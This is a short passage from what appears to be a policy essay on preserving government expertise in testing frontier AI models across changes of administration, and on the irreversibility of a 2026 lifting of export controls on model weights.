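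Skills last if people can keep using them. A plan can help by making sure that government is not the only employer. UK AISI, universities and the outside auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could all use people who can test frontier models, and those people could return to government when a president wants them. These employers cannot fully replace a government team, because they cannot see classified intelligence and companies may not give them the same access. Starting again with experienced staff would still be much faster than training new people.

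Irreversible results can also do harm. BIS removed the export control on model weights in 2026. If a later president restores it, nobody will be able to recall weights exported in the meantime.
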